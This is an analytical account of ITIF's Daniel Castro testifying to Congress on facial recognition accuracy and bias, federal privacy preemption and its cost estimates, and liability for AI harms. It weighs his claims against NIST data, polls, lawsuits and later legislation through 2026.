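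That report was subtitled "NIST Data Shows the Best Facial Recognition Algorithms Are Neither Racist Nor Sexist", a claim its figures only partly support. When NIST set the threshold to give white men a false positive rate of 0.01 percent, more than half of the 17 algorithms stayed at or below 0.03 percent for Black men, Asian men and white women. Up to eight did not, and the comparison left out Black and Asian women. Castro and McLaughlin also acknowledged that most of the algorithms NIST tested generally worked better on men and on people with lighter skin.

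Their better argument was that a large ratio can come from two tiny numbers. At one threshold, an algorithm from the company Camvi wrongly matched American Indian women 13 times as often as white men, but only slightly more than once in 10,000 comparisons. Castro had made the same point when Michael Cloud, a Texas Republican, asked how far the technology was from being acceptable. He said the best algorithms were already acceptable, with error rates of 0.01 percent, and that even ten times that rate was only 0.1 percent.

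He did not say which kind of error he meant, and the difference matters a lot in a database search. San Diego's police agencies had a database of 1.8 million mugshots, so a system that wrongly matched 0.01 percent of pairs would produce about 180 false matches per search. Police would need a much stricter setting, which the best one-to-many algorithms can provide. ITIF estimated that NEC-3, an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC, would have made 13 false matches and missed 33 people in the roughly 25,000 searches that San Diego ran in 2018. The estimate assumed that half the people were in the database and that the photos were as good as NIST's. NIST had used no surveillance video, so real results could be considerably worse.

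### The test on members of Congress

Facial recognition software had falsely matched three of the committee's members with arrest photos: William Lacy Clay of Missouri, and Mark DeSaulnier and Jimmy Gomez of California, all Democrats. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had used Amazon's software, Rekognition, to compare all 535 members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photos. It falsely matched 28 of them, about 5 percent.

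The ACLU had used Amazon's default threshold of 80 percent. That score measures how alike two photos are, not the probability that they show the same person. Checking 535 people against 25,000 others also required about 13.4 million comparisons, so a system that wrongly matched only two pairs in a million would still produce about 27 false matches.

Castro objected that the low threshold of 80 percent had artificially inflated the error rate. Amazon recommended 99 percent for police work, and Matt Wood, who oversaw machine learning at its cloud business, said the error rate would fall from 5 percent to zero at that level. If Gomez's photo scored 86 against a stranger's mugshot, for example, the system would report a match at a threshold of 80 but not at 99.

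Wood's figure of zero came from Amazon's own test, which used a different and larger collection of faces, so it did not repeat the ACLU's experiment. It also does not measure how many real suspects the stricter setting would miss. The main difficulty is that Amazon only recommended the 99 percent threshold, and users could choose another. In 2019 the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, Amazon's best-known police customer, told the news site Gizmodo that it did not use a threshold.

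Grother and colleagues at NIST describe systems used in investigations that return a fixed number of candidates, say 50, even when the suspect is not in the database. An investigator then decides which of them, if any, is the right person, and the researchers cite evidence that people often do this poorly. Castro argued that people are often more biased than computers at recognising faces. If so, leaving the decision to an investigator does not remove bias.

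### What the polls asked

Castro also told the committee that the public generally supported the technology. His main evidence was a December 2018 poll by ITIF's Center for Data Innovation, which he named in his written testimony but not in his opening remarks. The poll found that 26 percent of Americans wanted the government to strictly limit facial recognition. Support for strict limits fell to 18 percent, with 55 percent disagreeing, when respondents were asked about limits that would come at the expense of public safety. It was 20 percent if limits would stop airports from using the technology to speed up security lines, and 24 percent if they would stop shops from using it against shoplifters.

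The wording helps to explain the drop. Each later question paired a limit with a drawback. Castro reported no question about the harm that could come from having no limit, such as the police arresting an innocent person. Even the first question asked about strict limits, so someone who wanted shops to get consent might well have said no.

Castro also cited polls from organisations with an interest in the results. NetChoice, a trade association for online businesses, commissioned a poll in which 64 percent of Massachusetts residents said facial recognition could make society safer. FaceFirst, which sells the technology, found that 56 percent of Americans wanted shops to use it against thieves and dangerous criminals. Reservations.com, a travel site, found that 43 percent supported using facial recognition at airports and 33 percent opposed it.

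A 2019 survey by the independent Pew Research Center was closer to the subject of the hearing. It found that 56 percent of Americans trusted the police to use facial recognition responsibly, but only 36 percent trusted technology companies and 18 percent trusted advertisers. Castro cited the survey only for its finding that 86 percent had heard of the technology. ITIF's *Congress Should Support, Not Hinder Commercial Use of Facial Recognition Technology*, a press release issued the same day, called the evidence "clear" that consumers welcomed commercial uses. The polls suggest only that many people liked particular conveniences.

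### Castro's proposals and the other witnesses

Castro opposed bans and moratoriums, including narrow ones. After San Francisco banned its own agencies from using facial recognition, the city found that the ban also covered its employees' iPhones, which unlock with a face. He wanted a federal privacy law that would replace state laws and treat faces like other biometric data, such as fingerprints. He accepted opt-in consent for sensitive uses in areas such as health care and education, but not for every use, since a sex offender, for example, is unlikely to consent to being on a watch list.

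To improve accuracy, Castro wanted NIST to test cloud-based systems, which its procedures largely excluded, and to build a diverse set of face images for training and testing. He proposed that the General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, set standards for the systems agencies buy, including error rates by age, race and gender. Because companies sell the same products to private customers, he expected the standards to improve the whole market. He also wanted federal agencies to adopt the technology.

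NIST's results gave some support to the request for diverse images. Some algorithms developed in Asia did not have the large gap in false positives between Asian and white faces, and NIST suggested that training data might be the reason, though it had not studied the cause. Leong supported requiring government systems to pass an outside evaluation such as NIST's. But Castro did not say what error rate, or what difference between groups, would disqualify a product. ITIF later criticized opponents for refusing to name a sufficient level of accuracy, a complaint that also applies to Castro's proposal. Grother and colleagues observed that nobody had formally specified a tolerable difference for any use of biometrics.

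Whittaker thought standards were useful but insufficient. She warned that a company whose product passed a narrow test could call it safe regardless of how customers used it. Her examples included tenants in Brooklyn who feared that their landlord would use face scans at the door to harass and evict them, a fear that even a perfectly accurate system would not remove. She asked Congress to halt both government and commercial use in sensitive areas.

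Leong's position was between theirs. Like Castro, she preferred a general privacy law, but she wanted opt-in consent to be the default whenever a company identifies or verifies people, with few exceptions. She and Castro disagreed most clearly about schools. Castro had listed spotting a suspended student or a drug dealer as a benefit. Leong told Ayanna Pressley, a Massachusetts Democrat, that there was no good justification for using the technology in schools for children.

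Romine took no position on policy. He told members that a buyer must know which algorithm a system uses and what consequences an error would have, and that NIST does not test systems in the field. Leong said that most large customers, such as government agencies and stadiums, already used the best algorithms, which would support Castro's argument. Whittaker answered that there is no public record of who uses which algorithm. She also said Amazon had refused to submit Rekognition to NIST, while Romine said that he and the company had been discussing it for months.

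### The Illinois law

Castro cited the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 as an example of bad regulation. It requires companies to obtain written consent before collecting a person's face or fingerprint data, and lets people sue for at least $1,000 per violation. In 2019 the state's supreme court ruled that they could sue without showing harm beyond the violation itself, and Castro complained of a surge in class actions. He also said the law had unintentionally banned some products, because companies had blocked Illinois residents from using them. The law doesn't ban those products, but some companies chose to withdraw them from the state rather than obtain consent.

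Whittaker had nearly the opposite concern. She told Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, that people can use the law only if they discover that a company has misused their data and if they can afford to sue.

Three days after the hearing, the *New York Times* reported that the company Clearview AI had copied more than three billion photos from websites and was selling police a tool to search them. Most of the people in the photos would have struggled to prove an injury, but the Illinois law did not require them to. In 2022 Clearview settled an ACLU lawsuit under that law by agreeing to stop selling access to its database to most private companies nationwide. A law based only on demonstrated harm would have made that result much harder to obtain. Castro's complaint about cost also had some merit. In 2024 Illinois limited damages to one award per person, after a court had allowed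 a separate claim for every scan.

### How members responded

Republicans and Democrats both worried more about government surveillance than about commercial products. Jim Jordan of Ohio, the senior Republican, said he did not want to hamper the private sector unnecessarily. He proposed that Congress find out which federal agencies used facial recognition and stop them from expanding it in the meantime.

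Castro suggested requiring a warrant before the authorities track people's movements. Jody Hice, a Georgia Republican, asked whether the government had used facial recognition in a way that violated the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches. Castro said he knew of no documented case, and that a warrant requirement would create a record of requests to track people. Hice agreed, but he was less satisfied with Castro's account of companies' voluntary privacy principles, and said that writing down policies was different from protecting people who had not consented. Stephen Lynch, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked how to protect data from governments, and Castro recommended strong encryption.

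Mark Meadows, a North Carolina Republican, made Castro's point about the 80 percent threshold before Castro had spoken, but drew a different lesson. He expected false positives to disappear within months and was more afraid that the government would identify Gomez correctly and misuse the result. Gerald Connolly, a Virginia Democrat, also warned his party not to base its argument on errors that engineers would eventually fix. Castro's evidence of improving accuracy therefore did not resolve these members' concerns. Gomez accepted that the software would improve, but objected to people who played down mistakes, since someone could lose a job or go to jail because of one false match.

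### Testing, arrests and the law since 2020

NIST has since made it easier to compare algorithms. Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*, a trade press article on the agency's work in 2022, described a leading measure that divides the highest error rate of any group by the geometric mean for all groups. If three groups have rates of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.08 percent, the mean is 0.02 percent and the score is 4. Equal rates give a score of 1. A very accurate algorithm can therefore score worse than one that is equally bad for everybody, a weakness that Castro and McLaughlin had pointed out.

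NIST's *FRTE Demographics* includes a table of differences by age, sex and race for one-to-one algorithms, last updated in March 2025. Castro had asked for regular reporting of this kind, but NIST had already announced similar plans in its 2019 study.

Better algorithms have not prevented wrongful arrests. At the hearing, Clay Higgins, a Louisiana Republican, submitted a statement from Detroit's police chief and praised the department's success with facial recognition. Six days earlier, Detroit police had arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for a theft he did not commit. Facial recognition software had matched his driving licence photo to a blurry image from a shop's security camera. Officers then put the photo in a lineup, and a security contractor who had not seen the theft picked him out.

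Brenda Lawrence, a Michigan Democrat, told the committee that the chief had promised never to bring a case to trial based solely on facial recognition. That promise would not have protected Williams, because police also had the lineup. In 2024 Detroit paid him $300,000 and agreed not to arrest people based only on a facial recognition result followed by a lineup. By early 2025 the *Washington Post* had counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States after facial recognition matches. That is few compared with the number of searches, but police often do not disclose using the software.

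Castro had asked Congress not to impose a moratorium, but in June 2020 Amazon, a leading seller of facial recognition, voluntarily stopped selling Rekognition to the police for a year. In 2021 it extended the pause indefinitely.

Castro recommended that shops use facial recognition to identify known shoplifters, and his written testimony said that some had cut theft by 30 percent this way. In December 2023 the FTC accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using the technology for this purpose in hundreds of stores from 2012 to 2020 without testing its accuracy. The agency said the system produced thousands of false matches and was more likely to produce them in mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. It also said employees followed customers, searched them and accused them in front of their families. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for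 surveillance.

Castro could point out that the FTC acted against Rite Aid under existing law, without a statute on facial recognition. But it did so more than three years after the company had stopped using the system. Much of the injury was humiliation rather than lost money, so his 2016 test of "direct and tangible consumer harm" might have made the case harder to bring.

Maloney and Jordan both promised bipartisan legislation, but Congress has not passed a general law on facial recognition, whether a ban or the framework Castro wanted. In 2021 the Government Accountability Office, Castro's former employer, partly answered Jordan's question about federal use when it found that 13 of 14 agencies using outside systems did not fully track which ones their staff used. Congress has not ordered the purchasing standards either. In a 2024 memo, the White House budget office told agencies to check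 AI that affects people's rights for unequal results. The Trump administration replaced the memo in April 2025. Neither version set a maximum error rate for facial recognition.

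## Data privacy and AI liability, 2022 to 2026

In 2015, Castro told Congress not to restrict data collection. By early 2022, California, Virginia and Colorado had passed general privacy laws, and many other states were considering them. On 16 February that year, Castro told the Committee on House Administration, which oversees the agencies that serve Congress, that Congress should pass a federal law to replace the state laws.

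The committee's chair, Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, had written the Online Privacy Act with Anna Eshoo. The bill would limit what companies collect, create a federal privacy agency and let individuals sue. Rodney Davis of Illinois, the senior Republican, objected that the subject belonged to other committees. The Committee on House Administration's *Big Data* (2022), the printed record, shows Castro on a panel with three supporters of stricter rules: Shoshana Zuboff, a Harvard professor who had written a book on "surveillance capitalism"; Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC); and Marshall Erwin, chief security officer of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser.

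### The federal law Castro wanted

Castro said people should have a right to know how organisations collect and use their data, and whether a breach has exposed it. He said that in certain contexts they should also be able to see, correct, delete or move sensitive data. For example, a patient could take a copy of her health records to a competing service. These rights go beyond harm-based regulation because people could use them without showing injury.

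He still wanted Congress to leave out data minimization. He also opposed purpose specification, which requires companies to state in advance how they will use data, and privacy by design, which requires them to build in safeguards from the start. He thought all three would stop companies from finding new uses for data.

Castro's main argument for preemption was cost. He told Barry Loudermilk, a Georgia Republican, that most state laws had nearly the same requirements with slight differences, so companies repeatedly paid lawyers without making anyone's data safer. Foley & Lardner's *The Compliance Tightrope* (2026), a law firm's guide, says more than twenty states have followed California with laws that differ in their definitions, exemptions and deadlines, and that these differences determine whether a company must comply at all.

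In her written testimony, Fitzgerald (2022) instead asked for a federal law that would let states enact stronger protections. A company might still have to comply with 50 state laws under her plan. Castro's plan would give new rights to people in states without a privacy law, but Californians could lose some of theirs.

Loudermilk asked which state had struck the right balance, and Castro named Virginia. Its law leaves enforcement to the state attorney general, as Castro preferred. But it also limits data collection to what is reasonably necessary for the purposes a company has disclosed, which combines two requirements he had just asked Congress to omit.

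### Who should enforce it

Castro wanted the FTC and state attorneys general to enforce the law, with no private right of action. He proposed giving a company a period, such as 60 days, to correct a violation without penalty if it had caused no demonstrable harm. He again cited the Illinois biometric privacy law, saying that lawsuits under it had cost companies over $100 million in a year "without any real payoff for consumers".

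*The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws*, an ITIF study he had co-written a month earlier, reported otherwise. According to the study, Facebook had paid $650 million to settle one Illinois case, and almost 1.6 million residents would receive at least $345 each. Castro could still say that these residents had suffered no financial loss, but they did receive money from the settlement.

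Fitzgerald argued that without strong enforcement, companies would treat the small risk of a penalty as a cost of doing business. Zuboff added that private lawsuits let courts work out what a new law means in practice. Teresa Leger Fernandez, a New Mexico Democrat, agreed with her and said civil rights laws would have had no effect if people could not sue under them.

The witnesses also disagreed about which agency should regulate privacy. Fitzgerald wanted a separate data protection agency because the FTC had limited resources and a mandate that ranged from antitrust to laundry tags. Responding to a similar proposal, Castro said that privacy overlaps with fraud and security, so splitting the work between agencies would weaken protection. He was willing to consider more authority for the FTC, but not broad power to write rules on the design of websites and apps, because the agency was not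 made up of engineers.

Erwin had a more precise answer to the design problem. He wanted regulators to set standards for what counts as deceptive, though he did not want them to design the screens either. He was concerned about dark patterns, which are screens that trick people into sharing data, for instance by making them click through five pages to refuse. A browser can block a hidden tracker, but it can do little when a person deals directly with a deceptive website.

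### How ITIF calculated the costs

Castro told the committee that California's law would cost $78 billion a year, including $32 billion for businesses in other states. If all 50 states passed privacy laws, he said, the out-of-state costs alone would be $98 billion to $112 billion a year and more than $1 trillion over ten years.

The ITIF study estimated these figures statistically rather than by adding up companies' actual costs. It counted the privacy restrictions in each state from 2003 to 2021, gave extra weight to industries that spend more on software per worker, and compared the result with industry earnings. Each additional restriction was associated with a 0.39 percent fall in earnings. California's law added ten restrictions, so the study estimated the loss there at 3.9 percent of the state's $1.19 trillion in private industry earnings, or about $46 billion. The other $32 billion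 was its estimate for businesses outside California.

The model controlled for the year, the industry and the size of each state's economy, but not for other lasting differences between states. It also left out any benefit to consumers, such as fewer thefts of their data.

ITIF treated lost earnings as an equal loss in GDP, which is not always right. If a company hires a privacy officer for $100,000, its earnings fall by $100,000, but wages rise by the same amount and GDP does not change. The hire is still a cost to the company, and the officer might otherwise have done something more useful.

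ITIF checked its result against a study for California's attorney general by Roland-Holst, Evans and colleagues (2019), *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*. ITIF described that study as estimating costs of $55 billion a year, close to its own $46 billion, but the $55 billion was a one-time cost. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Comments on the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA)* gives the state's figures as $55 billion upfront and $16.5 billion over the following decade, or $71.5 billion in total. ITIF's annual estimate would come to $460 billion over ten years, so the two estimates do not confirm each other, although the center thought the state's figures were too low.

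Federal preemption would not save the full $1 trillion, which ITIF presented as the extra cost of a patchwork of state privacy laws over a single federal law. The model counts an out-of-state cost for an Ohio retailer that obeys California's law, even if Ohio has no privacy law, but a federal law would give the retailer similar duties. The ten-year total also passes $1 trillion only if yearly costs start near $98 billion, a level the model does not reach until its fifth year, when 32 states have laws.

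Castro said state privacy laws affected even the local florist and barber shop. According to his own study, California's law applied only to businesses that had more than $25 million in revenue, traded the data of more than 50,000 residents, or earned most of their revenue from selling data, so it would have affected few such shops. ITIF nevertheless assigned small businesses a share of the cost based on their share of payroll, without checking how many of them the laws covered.

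### The European example

Castro cited the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as a warning. He said Fortune 500 companies had spent nearly $8 billion to comply, an average of about $16 million each, and that European startups had suffered. EU surveys found almost no change in people's trust in the internet. Most companies reported that some of the most expensive requirements, such as appointing a data protection officer, served no valuable business function.

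It is fair to criticize the law for not increasing trust, since that was one of its aims. The complaint about data protection officers is weaker, because their job is to protect the people whose data a company holds, which may not benefit the company. In *Testimony to the House Administration Committee on “Big Data”*, a summary of his written testimony, Castro also advised Congress to give regulators enough resources. Fitzgerald could have accepted this lesson from Europe.

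Lofgren doubted that regulation had hurt California, her home state. She said more technology businesses than ever were starting up there and that Silicon Valley jobs were sustaining the state's economy. Her figures do not show what would have happened without the law. She also conceded that the law had not stopped the data collection it was meant to limit.

### Government data and the case for collecting less

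Castro's opening remarks focused on companies. Hugh Halpern, director of the Government Publishing Office, which makes passports and border-crossing cards, testified about government data. To make a card, the office receives the traveller's data in encrypted form and decrypts it only when needed. It deletes the data afterwards because "you can't leak information you don't have," Halpern said.

This is data minimization, and members of both parties supported it. Loudermilk, who had worked in Air Force intelligence, called Halpern's remark music to his ears and complained that Congress kept forcing businesses to gather more data. Fitzgerald said people would be much safer if companies treated data as Halpern's office did. But nobody asked Castro why the same rule would be wrong for companies. Based on his 2015 argument, he might have answered that Halpern's office needs a traveller's data for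 one known task, whereas a company may find a new use for it later.

### The AI Insight Forum, November 2023

On 8 November 2023 Castro took part in a Senate forum on AI, privacy and liability. It was one of nine AI Insight Forums that Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, organised that autumn with Democrat Martin Heinrich of New Mexico and Republicans Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana, who had questioned Castro about jobs in 2017.

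The forums were closed discussions among senators and invited guests, and no committee ran them. Schumer's office published the guests' written statements but no transcript, so Castro's statement shows what he proposed but not how any senator responded. A committee hearing is normally public, and its printed record shows which members challenged a witness and how he replied.

Castro (2023) listed five privacy risks and argued that none was fundamentally new, though AI might make some of them worse.

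| Risk | His example | The older problem he compared it with |
|---|---|---|
| Data breaches | A thief exposes someone's conversations with an AI therapist | Nearly 1,800 US data breaches in 2022 |
| Data leaks | A model reveals personal details from its training data | Search engines that turned up card and Social Security numbers |
| Surveillance | An employer tracks keystrokes and time at a desk | Attendance checks, security cameras and licence plate readers |
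| Inferences | Software detects a rare genetic condition from a child's face | Advertisers that guess a user's age or politics |
| Deepfakes | Students make fake nude images of classmates | A famous portrait of Abraham Lincoln with John C. Calhoun's body |

The comparison with search engines covers only part of the problem. Castro said the real issue was that the information was already public, but he had also warned that a model could leak private contracts or medical records from confidential training data. Removing one person's details from a trained model is also much harder than removing a link from a search engine.

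Faked images are old, as the Lincoln portrait shows, but that one took a skilled engraver. A teenager can now make a convincing nude image of a classmate in minutes, so many more people can become victims. Castro was right that the harm to each victim does not depend on the tool, and he still asked Congress to pass the SHIELD Act, a bill on intimate images shared without consent, and states to extend their laws to fake images. In May 2025 the Take It Down Act made it a federal crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI fakes.

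He also described a "technology panic cycle", in which fears about an invention rise quickly and then fade when most of the predicted harms do not appear. By his account, fears also fade because courts clarify the law and businesses respond to complaints. In those cases, the fears may have been justified and may have helped prevent the harm.

His other proposals mostly repeated earlier ones: a general privacy law, a single national rule on breach notification, and accuracy standards for the facial recognition systems that agencies buy. He now listed a right to opt out of data collection among the basic consumer rights, a clear change from 2015. He also asked for research on ways for AI services to use less personal data, such as a "privacy vault" that would replace names and other details with stand-ins before they reached a language model.

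### Who pays when AI causes harm

Castro wrote that liability should compensate victims and give businesses a reason to make safer products. He wanted the law to focus on the operators who deploy AI systems rather than the developers of the underlying models. He argued that operators should be able to verify that their systems work as intended, and to find and correct harmful results. He also argued that operators who ignored foreseeable risks should face harsher penalties than those who acted responsibly.

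Suppose a developer licenses a language model to a pharmacy chain, which uses it to answer customers' questions. The chatbot tells a woman that she can safely combine two drugs, and she ends up in hospital. Under Castro's rule, she would seek compensation from the pharmacy. If the pharmacy had never tested the chatbot on drug interactions, it was negligent and should pay heavily. The developer may have hundreds of customers, from law firms to toy shops, and cannot test the model for every use.

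If the pharmacy tested the chatbot carefully and the developer then introduced the error in an update, the pharmacy acted in good faith and should face a milder penalty, so the woman might receive little. Only the developer could have caught the mistake before release, and correcting it once would have protected the customers of every pharmacy using the model. This is the best argument for stricter developer liability, because the law should put the cost on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply.

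Castro replies that developers cannot easily foresee the risks of each application, while operators know how their products affect people. This argument applies to the untested chatbot but not to the faulty update. He could add that the pharmacy can negotiate a contract that makes the developer cover such losses, but a small pharmacy would have little bargaining power. American product liability law already offers a compromise, since the maker of a defective component can be liable for the injuries it causes. Castro used the word "focus", so he may not have meant to rule out such liability.

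Castro did propose one large exception for operators. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for what other people post, including text that a search engine quotes. He wanted Congress to extend this protection to content a service generates automatically from other people's information, because he feared many lawsuits against search engines that answer questions with generative AI.

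Castro's amendment could leave a victim of defamation with nobody to sue. For example, a newspaper might correctly report that an accountant testified against a fraudster, and an AI search engine might garble this and say she committed the fraud. An ordinary search result would have quoted the article correctly. The newspaper's report was true, and the amendment could protect the search engine, even though it made up the accusation, because it was working from the newspaper's article.

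### From the Senate roadmap to the SECURE Data Act

Schumer and his three colleagues published their roadmap for AI policy in May 2024. Like Castro, they supported a general federal privacy law and research on technology that protects personal data. But they said the law should address data minimization, which he opposed. They also asked committees to consider whether new liability standards were needed to hold both developers and deployers accountable, rather than adopting his focus on operators.

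There is better evidence that business groups used ITIF's work. A paper on privacy and AI by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), the country's largest business lobby, cites both the roadmap and ITIF's $1 trillion estimate.

In early 2025 Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and John Joyce, its vice chairman, set up a working group on privacy and asked for advice. ITIF's *Comments Before the House Committee on Energy and Commerce Regarding Data Privacy*, sent that April, repeated most of what Castro had proposed in 2022. Companies would need opt-in consent for sensitive data, such as health records and precise location, and could use other data unless people opted out. As with AI, the organisation that decides how to use the data would be liable, even when a contractor causes the breach.

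The comments contradict themselves on whether Congress should include a right to delete data. The introduction advises against it, but a later answer recommends it. The comments also oppose exemptions for small businesses because a small company can do as much harm as a large one. That reason is sensible, but ITIF had argued against state laws because of the burden on small businesses.

A more serious gap is that ITIF would exclude pseudonymized data, which carries a code instead of a name, from the definition of personal information. At the 2022 hearing, Fitzgerald described how a news outlet used supposedly anonymous location data from the dating app Grindr to expose a Catholic priest's private life. Under ITIF's definition, such data might fall outside the law until someone worked out whose it was.

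In *Maintaining a Light-Touch Approach to Data Protection in the United States* (2022), Castro and his ITIF colleague Ash Johnson estimated that letting both federal and state regulators enforce a privacy law would cost organisations about $210 million a year in duplicated work, compared with up to $2.7 billion for a private right of action. They put the yearly cost of a European-style or Californian-style federal law at $122 billion and that of a more targeted one at $6 billion. These figures measure costs to organisations and the economy, so they cannot show which law would leave people better off.

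The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT 2025) gave the working group nearly the opposite advice. It cited a poll in which 72 percent of Republicans and 79 percent of Democrats supported limiting companies to the data they need to provide their service. It also pointed out that both main earlier bills, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022 and the American Privacy Rights Act of 2024, had included data minimization. The 2022 bill would have overridden most state privacy laws, as Castro wanted, in exchange for giving individuals a limited right to sue. It passed the committee 53 to 2 but never reached a vote of the full House.

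Joyce introduced the SECURE Data Act on 22 April 2026. In a statement the same day, Castro said the bill reflected "the right approach to federal privacy" and avoided the box-checking of the GDPR (ITIF, 2026). The bill matches his proposals most clearly on preemption. ITIF also had a direct route to the sponsor because it had advised the working group that Joyce helped to lead, but many other groups had advised it too, and businesses commonly asked for preemption.

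The bill then went before a House committee, where EPIC opposed it. EPIC's *Testimony on H.R. 8413, the SECURE Data Act* argues that weak rules combined with broad preemption are worse than no federal law at all. This is true for people in states that already have stronger rules, but less obviously so for people in states that have none. By ITIF's count, 31 states had no comprehensive privacy law in March 2025. In June 2026, ITIF (2026) was still warning that protection was uneven and that a national framework was needed.

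### The fight over state AI laws

Congress was also debating whether to preempt state AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who had asked Castro in 2015 about Congress's role, led the effort in the Senate to remove the provision. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July.

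In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with laws his administration considered burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so he also told his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws, but Congress has not passed one.

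Supporters of preemption argued, much as Castro had about privacy, that companies cannot easily follow 50 sets of AI rules. But his privacy proposal would replace state laws with federal rights, while the House moratorium would have suspended state AI laws without adding any federal rules. In its 2025 comments, ITIF had advised Congress to keep privacy and AI separate because a privacy law would address many concerns about AI's use of personal data but not every concern about AI. For example, it would not help the pharmacy's customer, who was hurt by bad advice.
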